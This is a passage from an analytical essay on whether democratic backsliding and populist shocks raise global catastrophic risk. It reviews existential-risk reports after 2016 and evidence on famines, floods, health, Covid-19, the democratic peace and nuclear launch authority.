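The Global Challenges Foundation's *Remodelling global cooperation* (2016), published shortly after the US election, discusses nationalism more directly. In the foreword, the foundation's founder, Laszlo Szombatfalvy, called the "political drumbeat against globalization" deeply dangerous at a time when the gravest risks cross borders. David Held, a professor of politics at Durham University, described the world as at a crossroads between authoritarianism and closer cooperation, and named Nigel Farage's UK Independence Party among the signs of a rising far right. He added that exclusionary politics also came from the far left in Britain, France and Germany.

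Held argues that global deals have become harder to reach because more countries have to agree, the problems are harder, old institutions resist reform, and newer ones have overlapping powers. Cooperation stalls, so problems such as financial crises and mass migration go unsolved, and some voters turn to "strong man" leaders who promise decisive answers. These leaders then make cooperation harder still. Many people who voted for Farage's party or for Brexit would reject this account, because they objected to the European institutions themselves and thought a national parliament would govern better.

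Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote the opening chapter of the same report. Rees thought the biggest obstacles to a secure future were political, because politicians focus on their own voters and the next election, neglecting distant countries and future generations. But he was criticizing how democracies normally work. A government that no longer had to fear the next election might escape this pressure, and neither Rees nor Held examined whether it would then plan for the long term.

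### The Moskovitz and Tuna donations

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are among the most important donors to effective altruism through their foundation, Good Ventures. On 8 September 2016 they announced in an online post, "Compelled to Act", that they would give $20 million to help defeat Trump and other Republicans. Fortune (2016) reported that the pledge would make Moskovitz the third-biggest donor of the election. According to PBS, he had previously made only one federal campaign contribution, of $5,200 in 2013.

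The couple later added up to $15 million, for a total of about $35 million. Belfield lists the main recipients:

| Pledge | Where it went |
|---|---|
| $20 million | Clinton's joint fundraising committee, the Democratic Party's congressional campaigns, allied groups (including $5 million each to the League of Conservation Voters' fund and For Our Future) and some nonpartisan voter registration |
| Up to $8 million | Political advocacy groups, including $5 million to Priorities USA |
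| Up to $7 million | Nonpartisan voter registration and turnout |

The reasons newspapers quoted were about the character of American society. The Washington Times (2016) quotes Moskovitz asking whether voters would be driven by fear "towards tribalism" or continue towards tolerance and interdependence. He also called Trump's appeal to people who felt left behind "quite possibly a deliberate con". Trump's supporters could object that a billionaire spending this much on an election is also a problem for democracy. International Business Times quotes the couple's own "reservations about anyone using large amounts of money to influence elections".

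This spending is good evidence that two major funders thought the election mattered, but weak evidence of how they ranked research on democracy. They gave the money to campaigns and voter groups to affect one election, and US law bars private foundations such as Good Ventures from supporting candidates. A grant to study how weak institutions affect pandemic planning would have been a different kind of decision and would probably have cost much less.

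Belfield doubted that further donations of this kind would do much good. Clinton's campaign and its outside supporters had raised $687 million, $380 million more than Trump's side, and she still lost. The couple's $35 million was about 5% of that total, and an ordinary donor's $10,000 would hardly matter. Belfield thought supporting civil society groups, such as those that defend journalists or voting rights, was less important than the other options but perhaps easier and less crowded.

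### What the main reports covered

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) predates both votes, so it can only show what the field thought beforehand. Sebastian Farquhar, who directed the Global Priorities Project, covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, new technologies and natural disasters in his HuffPost summary of the report, and called on governments to coordinate more closely. He did not discuss whether governments might become less able or willing to do so.

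The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which Finland's foreign ministry paid for, came out after both votes. Belfield was one of its six authors. Its two paragraphs on global totalitarianism mostly follow Caplan. The report adds that such rule could "exacerbate other existential risks by reducing the quality of governance", but, as Caplan does, it applies this point only to totalitarian regimes.

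Existential-risk researchers had a theory of why governments neglect such risks. Each country bears the full cost of its efforts to reduce a danger while the whole world shares the benefit, future generations cannot vote, and people barely respond to the scale of a disaster. In one experiment, three groups offered $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. These explanations apply equally to healthy and failing democracies, so researchers could not use them to tell whether backsliding would make the neglect worse.

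*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017) makes three recommendations, chosen from more than 100 proposals with the help of over 50 researchers and policymakers. It recommends rules for research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, international exercises to prepare for engineered pandemics, and more diplomatic attention to existential risk. None of these is about protecting democratic institutions. The closest the report comes is a discussion of national offices that speak for future generations, such as Finland's parliamentary committee for the future and the Welsh commissioner. It warns that other politicians could easily ignore a weak office, but does not consider that a government might weaken one deliberately.

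Their plans also depended on political trust that the votes had put in doubt. They suggested that countries that already coordinate closely, "such as the EU or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership", might find it easiest to run a joint pandemic exercise. Britain was about to leave the EU but would remain in Five Eyes. They also suggested the 2015 Paris climate agreement as a possible model for building support, although Belfield's essay had predicted that Trump would withdraw from it.

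Timing partly explains this, since the report refers to a November 2016 conference on biological weapons as still to come, so some of it must predate the US election. That explanation does not apply to the later reports in the Global Challenges Foundation's annual series.

| Report | Treatment of bad government |
|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong, February 2015 | A separate entry on bad global governance |
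| Global Priorities Project, early 2017 | Two paragraphs on global totalitarianism |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks 2017*, September 2017 | No separate topic in the published summary |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* | No separate topic in the contents list |

According to PreventionWeb's *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017), that year's report covered climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes, followed by articles on climate tipping points, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. It also described the existing official bodies and rules for managing each risk. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) had a similar list. The series had included bad governance as one of its twelve risks before the populist shocks, but afterwards it treated governance mainly as a way of managing the others.

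Researchers at Cambridge developed a scheme with more room for politics. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorted scenarios by the vital systems they damage, how the damage spreads, and the failures that prevent people from stopping it. A government's dismissal of its epidemiologists would fit the last category. The framework later guided much of the Cambridge centre's research, but its general categories did not require researchers to study elected leaders who weaken their own institutions.

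### Why the alarm changed so little

Belfield argued that Trump had raised several risks at once, but still thought existing work on those risks looked very promising and had perhaps become more urgent. This view helps to explain the gap between alarm and research, since someone who believed that a reckless president made nuclear war more likely could reasonably respond by working on nuclear weapons.

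In GCRI's *December Newsletter*, Baum wrote that the election had made nuclear risk more important, and that people could no longer assume that only "normal politicians" would win. In the *February Newsletter*, Baum (2017) urged colleagues to take account of citizens outside their usual academic circles and to build support for sound policies among friends and relatives. This was a real change in which dangers to stress and whom to talk to, but it did not make democratic decline a subject of research.

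Researchers may also have avoided the subject because they needed governments of all kinds to listen to them. A report for diplomats that named the new American president as a danger would have lost some of its audience. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain the difference between what Belfield wrote alone and what he wrote with five colleagues for a foreign ministry.

These reports show what researchers chose to present to governments, and they are not a representative sample of the field's work. Research on governing advanced AI was also growing in the same years. A count of papers on domestic politics before and after 2016 would better measure how much research had changed.

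Some of the field's readers did encounter political science on backsliding. *[Review and notes] How Democracy Ends*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum from about early 2020, summarises a book by the Cambridge political scientist David Runciman and lists Bermeo's 2016 article as further reading. Runciman thought that executive aggrandizement looked like the biggest threat to democracy in this century. He doubted that even a healthy democracy could control existential risk, because voters respond to dangers they can see, and the first visible proof of an extinction risk may be the disaster itself. He still argued for keeping democracy because its randomness and constant change make it harder for a bad government to become permanent.

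## Do democracies prevent famines, epidemics and disaster deaths better?

Researchers can't directly test whether weaker democracies are more likely to let humanity destroy itself, but famines, floods and epidemics happen often enough for them to compare how different governments respond. The best-known claim is from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press.

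### Sen's argument

Sen thought famines were easy to prevent. They mostly kill poor people who can no longer afford food, so a government can save lives by creating temporary jobs that restore incomes. Even very poor democracies have managed this, including India during a drought in 1973 and Botswana in the early 1980s.

Elections give a government a reason to prevent famine, because voters and opposition parties will punish it if people starve. A free press also reports hunger in remote districts that officials have missed or prefer to ignore. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes Sen's description of a free press and an active opposition as the best "early-warning system" for a country at risk of famine.

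Sen mainly compares India and China. India had famines until British rule ended, including one in Bengal in 1943 that killed about 3 million people, but Sen argues that they stopped once the country became a democracy. In China, nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61, during the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced collective farming and rapid industrialisation. The government kept the policies in place for three years, and China had no opposition parties or independent newspapers to attack them.

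The Chinese case suggests that information alone isn't enough to prevent famine. Local officials exaggerated harvests to please their superiors, and Mao Zedong later admitted that without democracy leaders have "no understanding of what is happening down below". But when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao in 1959, Mao dismissed him.

Sen writes that China was doing better economically than India in many respects, but Penn World Table estimates put China's income per head in 1957 at about half of India's. A poorer population has less to fall back on when harvests fail. Poverty therefore complicates the comparison, but it doesn't explain why the Chinese government stuck to its policies while millions were dying.

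India's record is also much worse on ordinary hunger than on famine. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that India's normal death rate, which was higher than China's, caused more extra deaths every eight years or so than the whole Chinese famine. Myhrvold-Hanssen points out that newspapers pay little attention to chronic malnutrition because the figures barely change. This evidence suggests that democracy protects people better from sudden disasters than from slow ones.

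### When governments let people starve

Sen's argument assumes that a democratic government always loses more support by ignoring a famine than by fighting it. Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, show why this can be false. Famines usually affect only part of a country, and helping the victims costs everyone else something. If the government buys grain, food prices rise in other regions. If it imports grain, farmers lose income or taxpayers pay. A government that wants to stay in power will therefore act only when

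support lost by doing nothing > support lost by helping.

All governments face this trade-off, but they differ in whom they help. An autocrat depends mainly on a small elite and can compensate its members individually and let everyone else starve. A democratic government needs too many votes for that, so when it acts, it tends to help everyone affected. It is more likely to act when the famine affects a large share of the population or when foreign donors pay for the food.

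The 1966–67 drought in the Indian state of Bihar fits this account well. The state government refused to declare a famine before an election, and its successor declared one only in April 1967. The national government, run by the same party as the old state government, at first withheld help because it considered the state's leaders incompetent. Bihar eventually received about 2.5 million tons of grain, roughly half what it had requested, and most of it came from the United States.

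Official records imply about 50,000 extra deaths in Bihar in 1966 and 175,000 in 1967, or 1 and 3.5 per thousand in a population of about 50 million. The records are poor, and some demographers think they are not good enough to establish or rule out famine deaths on this scale. Sen's defenders can reply that Bihar was not a "substantial" famine compared with Bengal. But Myhrvold-Hanssen objects that Sen never formally defined a famine, which makes it too easy to exclude awkward cases.

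Plümper and Neumayer also tested their theory on 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Famines with recorded deaths | 9 | 26 |
| Average deaths | 43,000 | 82,000 |
| Deadliest famine | Sudan 1988: 250,000 | Bangladesh 1974: 1.5 million |
| Average without the deadliest | About 17,000 | About 25,000 |

Slightly under a third of the countries were democracies, and they had about a quarter of the deadly famines, so democracy did little to stop famines from occurring. Famines in democracies killed fewer people on average, but a single case accounts for most of the deaths in each group. Plümper and Neumayer's statistical model is better evidence of a real difference, because more democratic countries still have fewer deaths after it controls for income, population and civil war. The sample excludes North Korea because of missing data.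 Famine there killed at least 600,000 people in the late 1990s, so including it would probably have made autocracies look worse.

Some famines happened where Sen's conditions seemed to hold. Rubin notes in *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (2008) that Malawi had a free press, competing parties and a government that paid close attention to food. Rubin blames worsening relations with foreign donors, on whom the weak government depended. In *The Niger Famine*, Rubin also classes Niger's 2005 food crisis as a famine, and traces it to unfavourable prices rather than a collapse in food production. This supports Sen's view that people starve because they cannot afford food, but counts against the view that democracy prevents famine.

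Alex de Waal, a specialist on the Horn of Africa, sees modern famine mainly as a political act that governments and armies commit or knowingly allow. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), de Waal plots famines against V-Dem's scores for freedom of expression. Very few occurred in countries that scored above their regional average. The exceptions were mostly countries whose governments had collapsed or could do little, such as Somalia, or places where de Waal thinks a government was starving a minority, such as southern Sudan, Tigray in Ethiopia, and Gaza. Israel denies using starvation as a weapon and has rejected findings of famine in Gaza.

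De Waal concludes that most big famines "strike in the dark", but censorship may not cause them. A government at war may starve a region and silence reporters there for the same reason. The southern Sudanese famine of 1988 is a more serious problem for Sen's argument that elections and a free press prevent famine, because Sudan had an elected parliament and a relatively free press. These institutions protect people whom voters and journalists care about, and according to Myhrvold-Hanssen, southerners had too few seats in parliament and the press largely ignored them.

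### Floods and other natural disasters

Natural disasters are more common than famines, so researchers have more cases to compare. Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) examined annual disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

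Kahn's study mainly compares countries, while backsliding is a change within one. Other economists later examined 2,194 large floods in 108 countries between 1985 and 2008 and found that year-to-year changes in a country's income or institutions had no direct effect on how many people died. This is somewhat reassuring about the short-term effects of backsliding, but flood walls and trained rescue workers outlast the government that paid for them, so backsliding might take years to increase deaths.

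*Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large study, covers 2,225 floods from 2000 to 2018. It estimates deaths from each flood's severity, the number of people exposed and local living standards, then tests whether adding political conditions improves the prediction. Fewer people died where governments were accountable and effective, but recent armed conflict was the best predictor. Democracy and good institutions made a modest difference in typical floods and a much larger one in the rare floods that killed very large numbers, which are the most relevant to catastrophic risk.

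Vesco and colleagues could not cleanly separate the effects of accountability and competence, because countries that have one usually have the other. *Gimme Shelter*, a study of disaster preparedness, finds that democratic institutions do not protect people where officials are corrupt or incompetent. Backsliding could therefore do harm by weakening the pressure on leaders or by replacing capable officials with loyal ones.

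### Democracy and health

Most studies have found that democracy improves health, though a few have found little or no effect, according to *Democracy Matters for Child Health*. The most detailed evidence comes from *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019), a study of 170 countries.

One study compared 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000 with weighted averages of 55 countries that stayed autocratic. It chose the weights so that each new democracy and its comparison average had similar incomes, education, child mortality and urban populations. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, was 3% higher in the new democracies.

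Bollyky and colleagues also measured each country's "democratic experience", on the assumption that health systems take a long time to build. If s is a country's score on a V-Dem index of electoral democracy in a given year, from 0 to 1, its democratic experience D is

D this year = s this year + 0.99 × D last year.

Over 20 years, each extra point of democratic experience was associated with about 2% fewer deaths from heart disease and strokes. If a country's democracy score fell by 0.3 and stayed there for five years, the country would lose about 1.5 points of experience, and deaths from these diseases would be about 3% higher than otherwise. This assumes that losing democracy does as much harm as gaining it does good, which the study did not test.

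Changes in democratic experience accounted for 22% of the variation within countries in deaths from heart disease and strokes, but only 3% for HIV and 4% for malaria and neglected tropical diseases. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that foreign donors pay for much of the fight against HIV and malaria, even in autocracies. Heart disease gets little foreign aid and needs a working health system, so deaths from it depend more on whether a government has to please its voters. Rwanda, Ethiopia, Uganda and Myanmar each had undemocratic governments and a great deal of aid, and each added at least ten years to life expectancy between 1996 and 2016.

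Elections appeared to matter most. When Bollyky and colleagues removed free and fair elections from their measure, its link with heart disease, tuberculosis and road deaths was no longer statistically significant, whereas removing freedom of expression or association made little difference. The link with heart disease missed their strict 1% threshold, but the probability of seeing so strong a link by chance was still only about 5%. If elections do matter most, a country like the United States in 2025, which lost mostly legislative checks, might see little effect on its health.

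This evidence is weakest for epidemics. Most of the benefits are in chronic disease, and the study found no significant overall effect on HIV or most other infectious diseases.

### Covid-19

Nearly every government in the world faced the Covid-19 pandemic at about the same time. Early in the outbreak, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new disease, and Chinese officials told the WHO that there was no evidence of it spreading between people.

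*Democracy Promotion as an EA Cause Area*, a 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stated that Covid-19 had so far been deadlier in non-democracies. It cited an article in *The Economist* whose title referred to "diseases like" Covid-19 and whose evidence came from earlier epidemics.

Early research on the COVID-19 pandemic had mixed findings. *Political Regimes and Deaths in the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cepaluni, Dorsch and Branyiczki, 2020) found that more democratic countries had more deaths per head in the first 100 days, and had them sooner. *Democracy, Culture, and Contagion* (Frey, Chen and Presidente, 2020) found that autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but that lockdowns of equal strictness reduced travel by about 20% more in democracies.

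The early Covid death counts are hard to interpret. Many democracies are rich countries with old populations and busy airports, so the virus arrived early and killed a larger share of the people it infected. Autocracies also had more freedom to hide deaths. Researchers therefore turned to excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal level for the period. The WHO estimated that Russia had more than a million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, over three times its official Covid toll at the time.

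Comparisons of excess mortality during Covid-19 are also inconclusive. The WHO estimated 4.7 million excess deaths in India, about ten times the official figure, and the Indian government rejected the method. Any comparison of regime types also depends heavily on whether it counts India as an autocracy, as V-Dem does, and that classification is disputed.

The comparison also depends on when deaths are counted. China kept COVID-19 deaths very low for almost three years through mass testing and strict lockdowns, then abandoned the policy in December 2022, when many elderly people lacked up-to-date vaccinations. The government reported about 80,000 deaths over the next two months, while outside estimates reached a million or more.

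Later work mostly found that trust and state capacity predicted COVID-19 outcomes better than regime type did. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and found lower infection rates where people trusted their government and, especially, one another. If the link were causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%. Most of the variation in infections remained unexplained. *State Capacity in Responding to COVID-19* (Serikbayeva, Abdulla and Oskenbayev, 2021) found fewer deaths in countries with more effective governments.

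Formal preparedness was a poor predictor of Covid-19 deaths. A 2019 index of health security ranked the United States first and Britain second, but both had far more deaths per head than South Korea or New Zealand, which are democracies too. Vietnam, a one-party state, also kept deaths very low in the first year of the pandemic.

Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues (2021) compared 42 countries in *Populism and COVID-19* and found that excess mortality in 2020 was on average about 10 percentage points higher under populist governments, roughly double the rate elsewhere. They argue that populist leaders took fewer measures against the virus and played down the danger, so citizens took fewer precautions. Brazil's president Jair Bolsonaro, for example, called the disease a "little flu".

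This is some of the most direct evidence that a populist shock can weaken a country's response to a catastrophe, but it comes from only about a dozen populist governments in a single year. Voters who distrust experts are more likely both to elect a populist and to ignore health advice, so some of the deaths might have happened under any government. The 2020 results also don't cover vaccines. The Trump administration's vaccine programme was a major success, and Hungary under Orbán vaccinated quickly by European standards.

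Brazil also shows how democratic checks can limit the damage. In April 2020 its Supreme Court confirmed that states and cities could impose their own restrictions, and many governors did so against Bolsonaro's wishes. A leader who had captured the courts and weakened the states would have faced less resistance. The same checks could obstruct a president who wanted stronger measures, so they make a country's response less dependent on one person but don't always improve it.

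### Disasters nobody has lived through

Voters tend to reward politicians for sending help after a disaster but often give them no credit for preparing, since nobody can see the deaths that preparation prevented. Famines, floods and heart disease recur, however, so voters have some idea of what a government ought to do about them. Bussell argues in *Shocks and Politics* that people who have lived through one disaster can judge preparations for the next.

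In Bussell's example, a severe cyclone approached the Indian state of Odisha in 2013. People in areas that a similar storm had hit in 1999 left readily, days in advance. Many people in places the earlier storm had missed were reluctant to leave, and officials had to evacuate some by force. Bussell expects politicians to prepare most when voters remember a disaster and the opposition is strong. If voters have no such memory, even a strong opposition gives politicians only a low to medium incentive to prepare.

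Earthquake deaths show a similar pattern. Keefer, Neumayer and Plumper (2011), in *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention*, found that fewer people die in countries that have earthquakes often, for quakes of the same strength and location. At any level of risk, deaths are higher in corrupt countries and in autocracies with weakly organised ruling parties. Covid-19 also fits the pattern, since Taiwan had strengthened its defences after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and South Korea after the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a related virus.

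Voters have never lived through an existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic that kills most of humanity, and they could not punish a government after one. Plümper and Neumayer's reasoning implies that a threat to everyone should give a democratic government the strongest possible reason to act, because no unaffected majority would object to the cost. But this reasoning holds only if voters believe in the danger beforehand. Otherwise they will see only the cost, and a democracy may neglect the threat as readily as an autocracy would.

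The information mechanism might hold up better than the electoral one for global catastrophic risks. Jehn (2024) notes in *Democratic Resilience* that Switzerland, Britain, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada have published national risk assessments covering some of these risks, and knows of no equivalent from a non-democracy, though secret ones may exist. New Zealand's was initially classified and drew harsh criticism once it was public. Publishing an assessment doesn't oblige a government to act on it, but it lets outsiders find the gaps. Backsliding could remove this advantage even while elections remained free, because the advantage depends on officials willing to publish findings that embarrass their leaders.

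## Does the decline of democracy make war more likely?

Political scientists' best-known finding about democracy and war is the democratic peace, the pattern that established democracies rarely, if ever, go to war with one another. War between great powers is Ord's main example of an existential risk factor, and Stephen Clare has since estimated its effect on existential risk. If backsliding makes such a war more likely, it also raises existential risk.

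### A claim about pairs of countries

Democracies rarely go to war with each other, although they go to war about as often as autocracies do. Researchers usually count a conflict between states as a war if at least 1,000 people die in battle. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025) traces the first test of this peace between democracies to Dean Babst, who examined 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with freely elected governments. This was weak evidence, because democracies were scarce for most of that period and most pairs of countries never fight. But later researchers, comparing democratic pairs with other pairs, found the same pattern. In his 2017 review *Is Democracy a Cause of Peace?*, the political scientist Dan Reiter reports that essentially all scholars accept the correlation but dispute its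 cause.

Whether democracies have fought each other depends partly on which countries count as democracies. Britain and the United States fought in 1812, and the United States and Spain in 1898. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, when both had elected prime ministers and nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Owen explains the two older wars by arguing that peace requires each side to see the other as a liberal democracy. This criterion makes it too easy to exclude awkward cases after the fact. But if Owen is right, backsliding becomes dangerous once other governments stop seeing the country as a liberal democracy.

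### Voters, norms and threats

The oldest explanation, from Immanuel Kant, is that citizens who pay for wars will restrain their leaders. But this alone would make democracies peaceful towards everyone, which they are not. A second explanation is that democracies settle disputes at home by compromise and expect other democracies to do the same.

*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) tested whether voters are less willing to attack democracies. People in Britain and the United States read about a country that was close to building nuclear weapons, described at random as either a democracy or not, and said whether they would support military strikes against it. Support was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain, and 11 points lower in the United States, when the country was a democracy. Respondents saw a democracy as less threatening and thought it more immoral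 to attack one, but they did not expect the strikes to cost more or be more likely to fail.

Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy's *Separate but Unequal* (2025) argues that Americans imagine a mostly white country when they hear "democracy", and that race explains much of their reluctance to attack democracies. Tomz and Weeks reanalysed the evidence in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (2025). They found that none of the people who described the imaginary country in their own words in an earlier survey mentioned skin colour. People were also not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country. This is strong evidence against the racial explanation, but it doesn't show that leaders follow public opinion in a real crisis.

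The public in China is also more reluctant to attack democracies, according to *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*. So the reluctance seems to depend on the government of the country under threat, even among people who don't live in a democracy. A country that stops being a democracy might lose some of the protection that foreign public opinion gives it. How much is unclear, because the experiments described countries as either democratic or not, and a backsliding country is somewhere in between.

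A third explanation, from the political scientist James Fearon, concerns threats. Suppose a leader has publicly threatened war. Let w be the value of fighting to the leader, usually a negative number, and let a be the political cost of backing down. The leader will carry out the threat if

w > −a.

Suppose a leader has threatened a rival, and war is worth −5 to that leader. The leader will back down if doing so is worth −2, but will fight if it is worth −8. Voters can punish a leader who makes empty threats, so backing down is worse for leaders in a democracy. This gives them less reason to bluff and makes their threats more believable, so the two sides are less likely to go to war by misjudging each other.

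Public pressure can also make a crisis harder to end. *Democracies more prone to start wars* (Velasco, 2018) describes research in which this pressure gave elected leaders a stronger incentive than autocrats to start and escalate conflicts, with some exceptions. Backsliding would reduce the pressure, which could make a leader's threats less believable but also make retreat easier. Fearon's theory therefore doesn't settle whether a country with a captured press is more dangerous in a crisis.

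### Is democracy the real cause?

Democracies at peace with each other share other traits that may explain the peace. Erik Gartzke's theory of the capitalist peace attributes it to economic development, open financial markets and shared interests. Conquest is less profitable in a modern economy because wealth depends less on land. *The Suffragist Peace* (2024) credits women's suffrage, since women are on average less willing to support the use of force.

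Rosato (2003), in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory*, doubts most of the mechanisms above and suggests that American power kept the peace. After 1945 most democracies were allies of the United States and shared an enemy in the Soviet Union. If this is right, the erosion of courts in Hungary or Poland would have little effect on the risk of war. An American government that abandoned its allies could be dangerous even if American democracy were perfect. The worry would then be more about populist shocks than about backsliding.

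*Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (Imai and Lo, 2021) finds that such a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to explain away the whole pattern. Even if every democratic pair had it, only about 2% of the others could. By this measure, the democratic peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. American protection probably cannot explain the whole pattern, because the United States also protected many dictatorships, including Spain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. But the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because the pairs are not independent. Thirty democracies form 435 pairs, and one alliance can cover most of them.

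A further objection is that peace may come before democracy. Douglas Gibler and other scholars of the "territorial peace" argue that countries with settled borders need less military power at home, which makes it easier for democracy to develop. In *A Differentiated View on the Interplay Between Democratic and Territorial Peace Theory*, Honegger finds that an active civil society is associated with peace even after accounting for settled borders, but that the link between checks and balances and peace is confounded.

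Christopher Layne examined crises in which democracies nearly fought, such as the Anglo-American dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. He found that leaders backed down for reasons of power and interest, and that neither public opinion nor parliamentary debate showed much of a norm against fighting a fellow democracy. More recently, shortly before his second term, Trump refused to rule out using force to gain Greenland, a territory of Denmark, which is a democracy and a NATO ally.

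The evidence makes it likely that democracy contributes to peace between democracies, but how much is uncertain. It also leaves open what happens when a country becomes less democratic.

### When democracies decay

The number of pairs of democracies falls faster than the number of democracies. V-Dem's 87 democracies form 3,741 pairs. If ten of them became autocracies, 2,926 pairs would remain, so losing 11% of the democracies would remove 22% of the pairs. Most of those pairs, such as Uruguay and Botswana, would never have fought, so we can infer little about the risk of war from the number alone.

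The best-known warning about changing regimes concerns countries moving towards democracy. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder used nearly two centuries of data to argue that incomplete transitions often lead to war, according to the Cato Institute's *Electing to Fight*, a summary of their book of the same name. They reason that politicians in such countries must win mass support before courts, parties and the press are strong enough to restrain them, and that belligerent nationalism is an easy way to win it.

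Narang and Nelson (2009), in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?*, found very few cases in which incomplete democratisers with weak institutions took part in a war. Mansfield and Snyder's statistical result also depended entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. They published a defence in the same issue of the journal, but a finding that rests on one collapsing empire is a poor basis for predictions about today. The finding also concerns democratisation rather than backsliding. It is relevant to backsliding because it suggests that leaders who need votes but face weak institutions may profit from nationalism, and that idea needs separate evidence.

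The most direct evidence comes from Appel and Croco's *Democratic Backsliding and Foreign Policy* (2024). They argue that leaders who weaken democracy gain from foreign disputes, which impress supporters, draw attention away from the legislature and can justify emergency powers. These leaders also have less to fear if a dispute goes badly.

Appel and Croco used a database of events between countries from 2005 to 2018, which software compiled from about 275 news sources. They counted the hostile acts by each country towards each of the others every year, both verbal, such as threats and accusations, and physical, such as air strikes. They classed a democracy as backsliding if its score on V-Dem's electoral index had fallen by at least 5% within three years. They used the years without backsliding to estimate how hostile each backsliding country would have been towards each of the others if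 it had not backslid, and compared this with its actual hostility.

On average, one country committed about 12 hostile acts a year against another. Backsliding was associated with about 50% more, and other ways of measuring backsliding gave larger effects.

| How Appel and Croco measured backsliding | Extra hostile acts per year |
|---|---|
| V-Dem's electoral index | 6.6 |
| Polity, another democracy index | 9.7 |
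| Polity's rating of limits on the executive | 9.3 |
| V-Dem's rating of legislative constraints | 9.0 |

The result also held with the objective indicators of Little and Meng, so expert bias is unlikely to explain it. The last row is relevant to the United States, where most of the 2025 decline was in legislative constraints. That row also fits poorly with Honegger's doubts about checks and balances.

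The study is much weaker as evidence about war, because it counts an angry speech and a bombing raid as one act each, and speeches are far more common. Outspoken leaders probably also attract more news coverage, which would raise their totals. One of Appel and Croco's main examples is Orbán, who blamed NATO for Russia's war in Ukraine, vetoed aid to Ukraine and refused to let weapons cross Hungary. His allies regarded this as hostile, but Orbán presented it as a policy of peace. Turkey is a better example, since Erdoğan sent forces into Syria, Iraq and Libya as he consolidated power.

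Appel and Croco therefore offer evidence about how often crises happen, but not about how likely each one is to end in war. This distinction is at issue between Belfield and his critics. A backsliding leader who starts more disputes but can back down from them more easily might not fight more wars.

War can also weaken democracy, which makes any correlation between the two harder to interpret. *War and Democratic Backsliding*, a January 2026 paper on conflicts since 1948, finds that institutions weaken as soon as a conflict begins and continue to erode for nearly a decade. This happened only in some cases, including civil wars and conflicts the government won, so this effect probably explains little of the hostility between states that Appel and Croco recorded.

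### Leaders with nobody to stop them

Research on autocracies suggests that the number of people who can restrain a leader may affect the risk of war more than elections do. *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* finds that military dictatorships under one man start more conflicts than juntas, in which officers share power. Weeks (2012) finds that civilian autocracies whose party elites can punish the leader start conflicts no more often than democracies do. Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, finds that party-dominated regimes clash with one another about as rarely as democracies do. Not all research agrees. For example, the link between military rule and conflict can disappear once researchers account for territorial rivalries.

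Party colleagues restrained some Soviet leaders. They removed Khrushchev in 1964, and his gamble in Cuba was among their complaints. Putin faced no comparable check when he invaded Ukraine in 2022. At a televised meeting three days before the invasion, he rebuked his foreign intelligence chief for giving a hesitant answer. The Russian government blames the war on NATO's expansion. A more collective leadership might also have resented that expansion, but its members could have questioned the expectation of a quick victory.

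The loss of collective rule inside an autocracy may therefore also be dangerous. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, which let Xi Jinping stay in office beyond two terms. V-Dem's term "autocratization" can cover such a change, but "democratic backsliding" cannot, because China was not a democracy. A search for risk factors limited to democracies would miss it.

### Who can stop a nuclear launch?

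The procedures for using nuclear weapons include few ordinary democratic checks. Belfield noted that an American president faces no formal check on ordering a launch, and that a British prime minister can order one without a vote in Parliament. A president whom Congress no longer restrains therefore gains no new legal power over these weapons.

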